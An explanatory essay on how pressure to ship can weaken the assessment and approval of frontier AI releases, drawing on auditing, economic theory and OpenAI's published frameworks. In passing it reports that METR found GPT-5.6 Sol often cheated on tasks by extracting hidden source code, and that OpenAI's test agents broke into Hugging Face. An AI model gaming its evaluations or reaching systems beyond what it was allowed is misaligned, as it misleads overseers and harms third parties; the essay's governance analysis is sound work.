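# Independence of AI release approval from pressure to ship

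## What a release sign-off is and how pressure to ship reaches it

A release sign-off is a recorded decision, by a named person or body, that an AI system may go to its users. Companies that build the most capable AI models first test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks, and then add safeguards. Some risk remains, and the sign-off settles whether the company releases the model anyway. The company usually also judges its managers by a deployment target, which may be a launch date, a usage goal or a revenue goal. Anyone who has to meet that target has a reason to judge the remaining risk to be small.

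Aviation, banking, medicine and the armed forces have dealt with this conflict for decades. AI companies have faced it more recently, and delay is expensive for them. In November 2026, soon after Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from holding back new models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

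### One release, from test results to launch

A hypothetical company is about to launch a model that writes and runs software, and the head of product has promised it to customers for 1 October. Four weeks before that date, the assessor, the person or team that measures the risk and reports it, starts work. The assessor looks first at what the model can do and then at how well the safeguards hold. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a series from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this as the usual order. Without safeguards, the model breaks into 12 of 20 practice networks. With them, it refuses nearly every request for help with break-ins, but testers who split a request into harmless-looking pieces succeed in 3 attempts out of 100. The assessor reports these results, notes that no test session lasted longer than an hour, and concludes that a patient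 attacker could probably get useful help. This is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place.

An advisory group of senior researchers and lawyers reads the report. It recommends either testing for two more weeks with longer sessions or launching only to known customers. The approver, here a vice-president, reads both documents, decides to launch to everyone on 1 October with extra monitoring, and signs a page stating the risk, the conditions and the date. A board committee can stop the launch within the next three days. It does not, and the model ships.

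These people did different things that are easy to confuse. The assessor made an assessment, a claim about the world that later events can prove wrong. The group gave advice, which nobody had to follow. The vice-president accepted the risk. Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead despite a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. That person weighs the risk against the expected benefits of the launch, and two people with the same facts can reasonably disagree. An approver can also refuse, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The board committee had a veto only if nobody responsible for the launch date could overrule it. If the chief executive could, the committee was only giving advice, though with more weight than the group's. Real companies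 divide these roles in different ways, under their own rules and increasingly under law.

Distinguishing risk assessment from release approval helps locate a failure of candour, where candour means reporting the risk as one sees it, even when the report will delay a release. An approver can make a reckless decision on a candid report, and the signed page will show who made it. But if the assessor has understated the risk, even a careful approver with no targets to meet will sign for a smaller risk than the real one, so the approver's independence cannot correct for pressure on the assessor.

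### Where assessors and approvers sit

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, divides a company's risk work into three lines. The first is the operating teams, who make the product and own its risks. The second is risk specialists, who monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks both and answers to the board. The IIA acknowledges that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their work feeds into management's own decisions. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggested how AI companies could adopt the model, and *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) put the department that develops and operates an AI system in the first line and the risk management department in the second. The IIA's *Statements of Position* records a new version issued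 in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) found the core structure unchanged. In the invented company, the assessor belongs to the second line if the safety team is separate from the people who built the model, and otherwise to the first. An internal auditor would check whether the sign-off followed the company's rules and would leave others to judge the model's safety.

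Independence is the freedom of an assessor or approver from those who own the deployment target. It depends on whom the assessor or approver reports to, who pays them, who appoints and removes them, and who controls the information. An organisation chart settles only the first of these, and any one can fail while the other three hold. The IIA's professional standards (2024) address all four. Under them, the board should have the head of audit report to it directly, authorise that person's appointment and removal, approve the budget and support unrestricted access to records. Management still has some influence over pay, because the board only gives "input" on the head of audit's remuneration.

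In the IIA's example of a reporting-line problem, a head of audit reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which the same officer runs. Even if the board hired the auditor, sets the budget and guarantees access to every ledger, the auditor must still report bad news about the treasury to the person in charge of it.

In the early 1990s, a committee of the US National Academies studied how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software. The committee considered the safety office at the Johnson Space Center managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme provided part of the money for the office's software checks, so the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* did not consider the office financially independent. The committee was concerned that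 a programme short of money would spend the funds for checking elsewhere, and the checks would stop without anyone having forbidden them.

The effect of appointment is harder to isolate, because whoever hires a reviewer usually also pays them. One case that would isolate it is an outside auditor whose fee comes from a common fund, who answers only to the audit firm's partners and who sees every file, but whom the AI company selects afresh for each model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, calls for payment that does not depend on the result, but notes that this is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. It adds that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries.

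METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent AI example on the information side. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has its own management and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, takes no compensation for such work, though developers supply access to models and free usage. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published evaluation, and METR (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR also reported an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality, and said that it changed no conclusion or tone as a result of the review. The case is therefore evidence that OpenAI had this power, but not that it abused it. METR's independence on the other three sides is also imperfect, since OpenAI decides whether METR gets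 early access next time. METR warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about an evaluator's notes and records, warning that a developer with too much control over them could undermine the assessment, or at least its credibility.

Independence can slow down checking. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that outside checkers found errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that their findings took longer to arrive the further removed the checkers were from the developers. A team inside the development group is quick and well informed, but the committee thought it could "only barely be thought of as independent" because it belongs to the company that develops the software and reports to the same level of management as the developers. The committee added that such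 a team also faces peer pressure and may approve a faulty group decision without noticing.

### Five points where pressure enters

Suppose now that the head of product in the invented company learns that testing may run late.

Pressure to ship can most easily weaken a sign-off by cutting the time for testing, which doesn't require asking anyone to lie. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date doesn't move, the assessor has two weeks less. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days with its later model o3, and that people involved described less thorough tests. A source in Windows Central's account recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities emerged two months into testing. Both accounts are second-hand and rely on anonymous sources,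 and better tools might justify part of the cut, but a week of testing would miss a danger that takes two months to find.

The assessor may instead keep the four weeks but lose part of the scope. In the invented case, the obvious part to cut is the long sessions, which are slow to run and likely to produce bad news. The National Academies committee argued that checking should widen when errors would have serious consequences and deadlines are critical, but observed that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to narrow it. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure on safety teams at AI developers to narrow the scope or sign off early. They warn that a narrow test lets a company formally meet a commitment while leaving a critical risk unexamined.

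Pressure to ship can also soften the summary the approver reads, even when testing was done in full. "A patient attacker could probably get useful help" might become "safeguards blocked 97 per cent of attempts", with both statements true. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how widely an assessor's results can vary with honest choices of method. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. An assessor under pressure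 to ship could have reported only the 11-hour estimate and cited the standard method.

Reclassification removes the need for a summary. The company calls the model an update of its existing product, and its rules require a full assessment only for new models. No assessor writes a report, so nobody states a residual risk or has to accept one. Whoever picks the label has some discretion because, as Brundage and colleagues note, there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new certification.

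The remaining possibility is an override. An approver might launch even though the assessor reported candidly and the advisory group asked for two more weeks, or a chief executive might go ahead after the board committee said no. The first case isn't necessarily misconduct, since deciding against advice is part of an approver's job. But it leaves an obvious trace, because the file contains both the advice and a signed approval that conflicts with it.

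The other four leave no record as clear. If a test was shortened or narrowed, the file still shows a completed test. If a summary was softened, the file still holds a true summary, and after a reclassification there may be no file. To detect any of these, an investigator needs the original test plan, the earlier drafts, or the reasoning behind the classification. Outsiders seldom have them, and Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A low count of overrides is therefore equally consistent with approvers heeding warnings and with assessors having given up writing them. A veto also helps little at the four earlier points, because the committee that holds it will see either a document that raises no concern or no document.

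### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show what an approver with a launch target has reason to do, given assumptions about what the approver knows and wants, but not how often real approvers do it. Company rules and laws determine who formally holds which powers. Testimony and incidents can prove that something happened at least once at an AI company, but they may not show how common it is, because witnesses with a grievance may be more likely to speak and companies choose which cancelled launches to announce.

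There are few AI developers and their files are mostly closed, so much of the stronger evidence comes from other fields. The armed forces have written rules on who may accept how much risk, which can be compared with what commanders and programme managers do when a schedule slips. Accident investigators can obtain drafts, minutes and test plans, which can reveal a narrowed scope or a softened summary. But they investigate only after a disaster, so their findings leave out launches where the same pressure did no harm. In aviation, some of a manufacturer's employees certify its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Enforcement cases and surveys there give some idea of how common the pressure is, though only as far as people admit to it.

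Experiments give the best evidence of cause because researchers can randomly choose who is paid for approvals and then compare the judgements, though the stakes are usually smaller than in a real launch. Statistical studies of drug approvals and banks cover far more decisions, with real stakes, but the deadlines and risk managers were not randomly assigned. For example, a bank that gives its risk manager real power may already have been more cautious.

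## Theory: how an approver's targets change what approval means

Suppose that releasing an AI model now is worth 10, counting everyone it affects, and that an unsafe model would do harm worth 100. The expected harm is 100 times the chance of harm, so release is the right decision when that chance is below 10 per cent. Now suppose the approver also gains 5 personally from meeting the launch date and counts only half the harm, because most of it would fall on strangers. This approver weighs 15 against 50 times the chance of harm, and so approves release whenever that chance is below 30 per cent.

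The two distortions multiply. The personal gain alone would raise the threshold to 15 per cent and the discounted harm alone would raise it to 20, but together they raise it to 30. At a 25 per cent chance of harm, release loses 15 on balance, yet the approver comes out 2.5 ahead. This can happen even if the assessor reported the 25 per cent candidly and the approver believed it. Below 10 per cent and above 30 per cent, this approver decides as someone without a target would, so a record of sensible decisions on easy cases is weak evidence about the hard ones. An approver who takes the blame for harm but gets little credit for a useful release will err in the other direction and set the threshold too low.

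### What a clearance is worth

Approvers seldom know the chance of harm, so they infer it from whether the assessor raised a warning. Suppose 200 of 1,000 planned releases are unsafe, and a candid, well-informed assessor flags 90 per cent of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the safe ones. The assessor then clears 740 releases, 20 of which are unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that a cleared release is unsafe is 20 divided by 740, or 2.7 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for an assessor under pressure and for an independent assessor who sees too little.

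| Assessor | Unsafe releases flagged | Safe releases flagged | Releases cleared | Unsafe among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and well informed | 90% | 10% | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| Under pressure | 45% | 5% | 870 | 110 (12.6%) |
| Independent but poorly informed | 60% | 10% | 800 | 80 (10%) |

The pressured assessor behaves like the candid one but drops half of the warnings. About 69 per cent of the releases that each assessor flags are unsafe, so a company that checked only its assessor's warnings would find nothing wrong. But the releases that the pressured assessor clears are nearly five times as likely to be unsafe as those the candid one clears. An approver who takes these clearances at face value accepts a risk of 12.6 per cent while believing it is 2.7 per cent, and release stops being worthwhile at 10 per cent.

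Suppose the company replaces the pressured assessor with an outsider who has nothing to gain from the launch but sees only part of the evidence. The unsafe share of cleared releases falls from 12.6 to 10 per cent, whereas a candid assessor with good information would reduce it to 2.7 per cent. If every unsafe release does the full harm of 100, shipping whatever the candid assessor clears is worth 5,400 over the 1,000 releases, while shipping whatever the pressured one clears loses 2,300. Shipping whatever the outsider clears is worth exactly zero, the same as never releasing anything. Independence therefore gains little when the assessor is poorly informed, though how little depends on how much access the outsider loses. If the outsider caught 80 per cent of the unsafe releases, 5.3 per cent of the cleared ones would be unsafe.

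An approver with the 30 per cent threshold would ship with no assessment at all, because the chance of harm is then 20 per cent. Only a warning can change that decision, so a thorough assessment puts the launch at risk and gives this approver no benefit.

### Paying for the date

It is easy to measure whether a release met its launch date, but hard to measure how carefully someone reviewed it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides limited attention between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. An hour on either task takes the same effort. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured output. If that rate is above zero, an extra hour raises the worker's pay only if it goes to the measured task, so the worker gives that task all their attention.

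When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to set the bonus rate at zero and pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time but can't put courtesy or attention to detail into a contract, so a bonus for punctuality would shift the contractor's effort from both to finishing on time. The contractor still works on a fixed wage because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

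An approver with a launch bonus also has a task that goes unmeasured, which is to read the assessment properly and ask, for instance, why no test session lasted longer than an hour. The company cannot pay for this as well, because it has no good measure of it. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by cutting the reward for competing tasks, which here means cutting the launch bonus. They also show that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, with weak ones. By that reasoning, the head of product should not approve releases, however honest and able that person is. They concede that some tasks are hard to separate, because a worker can always trade attention to detail for speed within a single piece of work. The people who build a model will face that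 trade-off no matter who approves its release.

The argument depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. If doing one makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task can help the unmeasured one too. Early safety testing might help a team ship on time in this way, since it can prevent expensive rework just before launch, but a request for two more weeks of tests, made four weeks before a promised date, conflicts with meeting that date. As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff rather than outside agents when individual sales were hard to measure. They also cite fast-food chains, which typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentives, while franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales. This evidence supports their account of how companies set pay, but it does not measure how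 much a bonus reduces the care people take with unmeasured work.

### How warnings get lost

An assessor on a flat salary may still stay silent if the people being assessed can reward silence. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published as a journal article in 1986) added a supervisor to the usual model of an employer and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how favourable the worker's conditions are, and sometimes learns nothing. The employer cannot tell which has happened, so the supervisor can hide the proof and report having found nothing. A worker who would lose from disclosure has a reason to pay for this silence. The employer can prevent the deal by making disclosure worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence is to the worker, or by reducing what the worker stands to lose. Both are costly, and Tirole concluded that collusion of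 this kind can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

In an AI company, a head of product would usually reward an assessor for withholding a warning with favours rather than money, such as a good reference, a place on the next project or an easy working life. If a delay means a loss of 5 for the head of product, and favours are worth as much to the assessor as they take from the head of product to provide, the company must either make a candid warning worth at least 5 to the assessor or reduce the head of product's loss from a delay. Tirole's main assumptions are that the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it, and that each side can rely on the other to keep an agreement no court would enforce. The second is more plausible between colleagues who will work together for years than between strangers.

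The supervisor and the worker can also agree beforehand that the supervisor will not investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover this kind of collusion and found that the employer can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Long test sessions on an AI model are not cheap, and if the assessor agrees to skip them, there is no finding to conceal.

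Information can be lost even without a deal. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who knows something a decision-maker needs to know but wants a somewhat different decision. Suppose that risk runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that the approver wants one unit of precaution for each unit of risk. The assessor, who feels some of the pressure to ship, would prefer 10 units fewer. If the approver took exact figures at face value, the assessor would report 30 when the risk was 40. The approver, knowing this, would add 10 back, and the assessor would then have to go lower still, so the approver could not rely on any exact figure.

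A coarse report can still give the approver some information. With these numbers, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" for risks up to 70 and "high" for anything above. The approver chooses 35 units of precaution after "low", which suits the average of the risks from 0 to 70, and 85 after "high". At a true risk of 70, the assessor would like 60 units, midway between 35 and 85, and so has no reason to shift the boundary. But a risk of 69 then receives the same 35 units as a risk of 5. If the assessor wanted only 5 units fewer than the approver, three messages would be possible, and at a gap of 25 or more the approver would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that messages take this form under quite general conditions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later repaired an error in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

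How precisely an assessor reports risk to an approver depends on how far apart their aims are, regardless of whose aims are better. A neutral assessor who reports to an approver with a launch target has a reason to exaggerate the risk, and the approver has a reason to discount the warning. If both want to ship, they can be completely frank with each other and still release a model with a 25 per cent chance of harm. Making the assessor independent while leaving the approver with the target may therefore make the reports less precise.

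Crawford and Sobel assume that the assessor faces no penalty for lying, that nobody can check the assessor's claims, and that the approver knows how far the assessor's aims differ. Real reports contain test logs that can be checked, and false statements can end careers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with an adviser who faces a substantial penalty for lying. Such an adviser still slants the report, but the reader corrects for the slant and is not systematically deceived.

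### Who really decides

The right to refuse a release gives an approver little control if they have no time to read the file. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes it, while a superior decides how much effort to spend on learning the facts. A superior who is informed picks the project they prefer, but one who is uninformed approves whatever the subordinate suggests, for fear of choosing something worse.

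If the subordinate has a proposal ready 90 per cent of the time and the superior learns the facts in 80 per cent of cases, the subordinate's preference decides 18 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.9). If a rushed schedule cuts the superior's figure to 20 per cent, the subordinate's preference decides 72 per cent of the time, although the organisation chart is the same. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors investigate less when a decision is urgent and when they have many subordinates. The hypothetical company's board committee has formal authority over the launch, but because it has only three days to use its veto, most of the real authority lies with whoever wrote the papers it reads.

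Aghion and Tirole find that when a subordinate's aims diverge sharply from a superior's, the subordinate withholds information that would help the superior investigate, because a well-informed superior would overrule the proposal. A strong veto may therefore leave its holder with less information.

The main assumption is that acquiring information takes effort. The basic model also assumes that the subordinate's proposals never leave the superior worse off than doing nothing, so approving them blindly is reasonable. This second assumption fits AI releases less well. An approver who knows that 12.6 per cent of cleared models are unsafe ought to refuse when in doubt, unless a deployment target has already moved the threshold to 30 per cent.

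Aghion and Tirole also give an argument against close supervision. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, and in their model a company does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded and cannot interfere too often. They limit this argument to the search for new ideas. Where everyone knows in advance what would count as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more supervision improves behaviour. Release approval involves both situations. Narrowing a test plan to meet a date is recognisable misconduct, but an approver who rewrites every test plan could discourage the initiative needed to discover a danger that nobody has thought of.

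### Setting advocates against each other

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two assessors with opposite biases can do better than one unbiased assessor. In their model, the decision-maker can reward investigators based on the resulting decision but cannot measure how hard they searched. For example, one investigator might have to search both for reasons to launch more widely than planned and for reasons to launch less widely. The plan stays the same if the investigator finds strong evidence on both sides or finds nothing. If the company pays only when the plan changes, an investigator who has found evidence on one side has a reason to stop, since evidence on the other side would cancel it. If it pays when the plan stays the same, it rewards the investigator for not searching at all.

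Using two investigators solves this problem. One is rewarded if the case for launch prevails and the other if the case for restriction does, so each has a reason to keep searching. Each may hide evidence that hurts its own side, but the opponent has a reason to find it. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper extending this work, concludes that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under this arrangement, even when the employer can pay directly for information.

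This suggests that an assessor in an AI company's approval process need not be neutral, so long as someone equally capable argues the other way. But the arrangement depends on a decision-maker who wants the right answer. If the vice-president who hears both sides is responsible for meeting the launch date, the case for delay has to clear a threshold of 30 per cent, however well its advocate presents it. The two sides also need comparable access and staff, but a product team usually has far more of both than the people looking for reasons to delay.

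### Bias that nobody notices

In all five economic models, people act deliberately when they hide a finding as assessors or discount the harm as approvers. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) wrote *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts. Drawing on psychological experiments, they argue that such deliberate bias is the exception, and that most compromised professionals sincerely believe in their own judgements. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more severely, and they cannot reliably stop doing this even when they try. Moore and colleagues call the gradual result "moral seduction".

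Moore and colleagues give the example of an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass. A year later the client goes slightly further, and the auditor doesn't object because that would mean admitting the earlier decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will soon fix it, and by the fourth the auditor and client are working together to hide what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about what happened at Andersen, and do not document the steps. An AI company could follow a similar pattern if it accepted one shortened test before a minor release and then treated that length as normal.

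Two of their other points apply closely to release approval. First, people are more cautious when they make their own proposal than when they approve or reject someone else's, and an approver normally does the latter. Second, people who must justify themselves to a boss with known views tend to find reasons for agreeing with the boss, often without realising it. They become more self-critical when they answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they cannot guess. An assessor who knows that the vice-president has promised a release on 1 October can easily guess that the vice-president wants it approved.

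### Where the predictions differ

An observer cannot tell a calculating approver from a self-deceived one by the decision alone. Someone who knows the chance of harm is 20 per cent but counts only half the harm acts the same as someone who counts all of it but sincerely believes the chance is 10 per cent. With the same personal gain of 5, both ship up to a true chance of 30 per cent. Without that gain, the sincere approver still ships up to a true chance of 20 per cent despite caring about every victim, so good character does not protect against this error.

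Penalties affect the two approvers differently. Suppose the approver will personally lose 50 if harm occurs. The calculating approver now weighs 15 against 100 times the probability of harm, so the threshold drops from 30 to 15 per cent. The sincere approver adds the 50 to the full harm of 100 but still halves the probability, so the threshold drops only to 20 per cent. In this example the penalty makes both approvers more cautious, a less bleak result than Moore and colleagues' own view. They call penalties an inadequate answer, partly because auditors weigh a distant and uncertain punishment against the certain and immediate consequences of disappointing a client. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, similarly argues that calling the problem corruption wrongly implies that exhortation or the threat of sanctions can solve it.

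The two accounts disagree more sharply about disclosure. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an approver who knows about the assessor's bias allows for it correctly. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were still swayed by advice they knew to be slanted, and in which advisers sometimes gave worse advice after disclosing their interest. The accounts also differ on what an assessor would say in private. A calculating assessor would give the true figure if paid for accuracy and free of any consequences, while one who has come to believe the softened summary would repeat it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) reports experiments in which private judgements were biased in the same way as public ones.

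Investigators should also expect different evidence under each account. If Tirole is right, somebody arranged the silence and may have left a message about it. Moore and colleagues expect no incriminating message in most cases, because nobody intended anything wrong. Their main example, Andersen, fits this only in part. The firm had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to professional standards, and its most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Someone inside the firm had reported a problem, so the failure at the top looks more like a decision made with a 30 per cent threshold than a danger nobody noticed.

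Because they distrust penalties and disclosure, Moore and colleagues would change the auditor's position. They propose that the board's audit committee choose the auditor for a fixed term, during which the client could not dismiss it. A different firm would then take over. The auditor would sell the client no other services, its staff could not take jobs there, and it would make its own assessment. Most of this would also work against an auditor who deliberately favored the client, so a company could adopt it without first settling whether bias is deliberate or unconscious. The independent assessment draws most on psychology, because the auditor would make a judgment rather than approve the client's.

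The evidence from auditing was weaker than these proposals might suggest. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors harms audit quality, that researchers disagreed about whether large consulting fees bias auditors, and that results from studies of compulsory rotation were mixed. A critic, Nelson, urged regulators to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk, and that the auditing industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a system it profited from.

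## Company rules and laws: who may approve an AI release

Most companies that build the most capable AI models publish a document explaining how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That paper scores the documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features the documents share. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them, although laws in California and the EU now impose duties related to them.

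The formal independence of an approval depends on who assesses the risk, who accepts the remaining risk, who appoints and removes those people, and who can overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough detail to trace a release from the first test to the final decision.

### OpenAI's chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, OpenAI defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model needs them during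 development as well.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on a new model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached either level. It can also ask for deeper testing. A separate Safeguards Report describes the protections, how well they work and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to accept the residual risk and release the model.

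Suppose the hypothetical company with the 1 October launch adopted these rules. The advisory group would read that a patient attacker could probably get useful help, and would ask for two more weeks of tests. The chief executive could refuse. They could also decide before the group had met, because OpenAI states that leadership can act without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". The framework also does not prevent the chief executive from naming the head of product, who promised customers the launch date, as the approver.

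The chief executive or designate also appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. A member who wants another term has a reason to please the person who receives the group's advice, though a chief executive who values candour could also use the short terms to replace someone who never objects. OpenAI does not bar members from being responsible for deployment targets. The group consists of company leaders from several functions, so some may well have their own launch dates to meet.

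There is a reasonable case for this design. If the group could block a release by failing to reach a view, no one would be answerable for the veto. Under OpenAI's rules, one identifiable person accepts the risk. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, so a decision against the group's advice would be hard to hide from them.

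The assessors have less written protection than the advisers. The framework describes their reports in detail but does not reserve the work for a particular team, and it makes leadership responsible for resources. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The framework would not prevent such a change, because a chief executive can move assessors to other work without amending it.

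OpenAI tells the advisory group to keep any further actions "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group has to consider delay when it gives advice. A group following this instruction might ask for one long test session instead of ten. That could be sensible, or it could be the narrowing of scope that Brundage and colleagues warned about, and an outsider reading the recommendation could not easily tell which.

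OpenAI's rules on reclassification are stronger. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, significant changes to how it offers an existing model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. In unclear cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies. A product team therefore cannot decide this itself by calling a new model an update, if someone recognises that the case is unclear and brings it to the group.

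Under the 2025 text, the board supervises releases but does not have to approve them beforehand. Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". If it does so after launch, it can stop further use of the model but cannot undo what users have already done with it. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described much the same division of roles in an update for the Paris AI summit, with the advisory group making recommendations, leadership deciding, and the board committee overseeing major releases.

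### What the chief executive may not approve

OpenAI's framework also bars the chief executive from releasing a High model unless its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so the limit depends on the judgement of the advisory group and, ultimately, the chief executive.

The rule for Critical models looks firmer. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, in *Path to Astra*. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected that OpenAI had given this rating without first adding the missing standards, and that it was improvising safeguards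 when they were already needed. OpenAI did pause some training and testing of Astra. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI specifies the safeguards that end a halt, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree that they are good enough.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements in the relevant area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The chief executive still makes the decision, and the board has no additional role.

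The chief executive also controls the framework's text. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual process, ending with leadership. When the approver can amend a limit, the limit works mainly by making the change visible, since someone would have to delete or weaken a published sentence.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

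OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra was approaching the Critical level. OpenAI presented the changes as both a response to the break-in and part of a broader tightening of standards.

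OpenAI appears not to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its newest practices. These centre on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework from 7 October to 9 November. The approval rules of April 2025 therefore seem to remain in force 19 months later, for models far more capable than those OpenAI had when it wrote them.

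OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, may hint at what will replace them. Under the process it describes, a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external release. That puts a formal check earlier than before. But OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, whereas the 2025 framework requires the group to review each covered deployment. OpenAI may be making the group's part optional, or it may simply be describing many smaller decisions in loose terms, and the rewritten framework would have to make clear which.

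### A second OpenAI framework, written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the new laws. It serves as OpenAI's required safety framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the gravest risks.

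The new framework forbids release if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless OpenAI adds safeguards that reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. In the invented company, the justification might assume that attackers give up within an hour. If monitoring later found attackers persisting for days, the approval would no longer be justified. Having the reasoning in writing makes such a problem easier to detect, but only for people who can read it.

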